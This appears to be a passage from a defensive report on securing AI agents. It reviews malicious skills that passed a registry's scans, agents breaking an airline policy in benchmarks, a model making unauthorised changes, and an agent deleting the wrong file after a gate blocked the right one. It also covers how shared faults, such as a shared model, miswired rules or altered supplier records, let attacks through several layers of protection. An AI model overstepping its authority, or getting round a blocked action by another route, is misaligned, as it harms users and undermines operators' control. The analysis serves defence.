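| Two assistants for stock traders that installed data-stealing software | One passed the registry's audit; the other had no verdict | A rule against running downloaded code |
| An integration for online services that also installed such software | A file exceeded the size many scanners will process | Treating an incomplete scan as unknown; the same rule on downloads |
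| A financial adviser that steered users to links paying its author | The recommendations came from a website after installation | A list of permitted websites |
| A scheme that pooled agents' cryptocurrency to profit from a token launch | The harm lay in the purpose of the payments | A list of permitted recipients |

Some of the failures involved threats that were already known. The two trading assistants used the same pattern as more than 300 skills in an earlier campaign. JFrog, another security company, had publicly described the skill with the oversized file in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. VirusTotal had rated that skill clean. Unit 42 writes that ClawScan's review was still open, but Unit 42's screenshot shows a pass. Either way, the registry had failed to act on a public warning, and daily scans don't help if the scanner skips the oversized file each time.

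A rule against running downloaded code, like the one in Pheo's gate, doesn't depend on recognising the malware. The financial adviser is harder to stop, because its user may willingly follow a bad recommendation.

The five missed skills aren't enough to calculate a miss rate. They equal about 2% of the 206 skills that the registry labelled malicious at the end of May, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many harmful ones it may have overlooked. It also doesn't report whether anyone lost money or data, or whether other controls stopped the skills on users' machines. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such threats, which gives Unit 42 a reason to publicise failures.

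Incident reports mostly record attacks that succeeded or came close. Companies rarely publish the attacks their payment rules blocked, and may not recognise a blocked tool call as an attack. Attacks that nobody noticed are also missing. The reports can therefore show that a layer can fail, and sometimes why, but not which layer prevents the most harm.

### Agents that break rules without an attacker

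An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody has planted an instruction for an injection detector to find. Yu and colleagues measured this on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench tests of simulated customer service. Their agent had an airline's written policy in its prompt, but 234 of the 353 changes it made (66.3%) broke at least one of the rules the researchers checked. Many of these violations involved confirmation, and the rate falls to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer counts as confirming several changes announced together.

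With NOMOS enforcing the policy, 3 of 116 changes broke a rule. The agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which may reflect a real improvement. Yu and colleagues counted only violations of the clauses they had encoded, so the agent may have broken other parts of the policy unnoticed.

Without a defence, the smaller model in Aljumaily and colleagues' study made unauthorised changes in 40% of harmless runs. The task monitor prevented all of them, and task completion rose from 50% to 71%, partly because the agent could no longer disrupt its own work. The larger model made no such changes. Permissions may therefore matter most for operators who run a small model to save money, although a stronger model can also misread a vague request.

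Blocking an action can cause an agent to take a wrong one instead. In one NOMOS run, a user asked the agent to delete a particular file. The gate wrongly blocked the deletion, and the agent deleted a different file. The gate allowed this because the second file's identifier, "1", also appeared in the user's request as a list number. An error message with an instruction to stop and ask the user would be safer than one that leaves the agent to find another way.

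### One fault that defeats several layers

Layers add less protection if one fault can disable several of them, as can happen when they share a model. Aljumaily and colleagues used the same model as agent and detector, so replacing a larger model with a smaller one weakened both. ClawHub runs a similar risk because its judge and some of its scanners rely on language models. Chrome's planner and critic both use Gemini, but they receive different inputs, so text that misleads the planner doesn't reach the critic unfiltered.

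Configuration errors can be harder to notice than a bad model. In an early version of NOMOS's rules for office work, five of six connections between rules and tools did nothing because they looked for a "recipient" field that the tools did not have. The rules appeared to be in force, but attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% without a defence. Yu and colleagues later added a check that detects this mismatch.

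The researchers also tried installing rules without any of their checks. In the airline test, 8 of 14 rules couldn't work. In a similar test for a retailer, one rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools for logging in. Customers soon complain about a fault like that, but not about a rule that never refuses anything. To find faults of the second kind, the firm can propose a payment to an invented account after every change to the system and check that the payment tool refuses it.

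Combining layers can introduce faults. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes four defences for an agent's stored memory. When the developers wrapped the defences around one another, one of them lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The failure caused a crash, so the developers noticed and fixed it, but they point out that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

Layers can also come to depend on each other when an operator tries to save effort. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, one set-up had weaker permission rules and relied on provenance labels to decide when to ask a person. While the labels worked, raising the threshold for asking about dangerous actions saved effort by removing questions that seemed redundant. When the labels failed completely, 7.7% of runs included a dangerous action, compared with 1.7% under the original threshold.

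Confirmation has a similar weakness if the agent controls it. A misled agent shouldn't write the request, as an earlier section explained, and it shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether to ask. If it has mistaken a payment for a harmless step, it might never ask about it. Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" for purchases and messages, which is weaker than the fixed rule for listed banking sites.

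At the small firm, the most serious shared weakness could be the supplier records. The payment tool reads its list of permitted accounts from them, the provenance check treats them as a trusted source, and the confirmation window takes the supplier's phone number from them. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change both the account number and the phone number, the fraudulent payment will pass all three controls, and the person who answers the phone will confirm it. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the phone numbers in a separate list that a different employee maintains.
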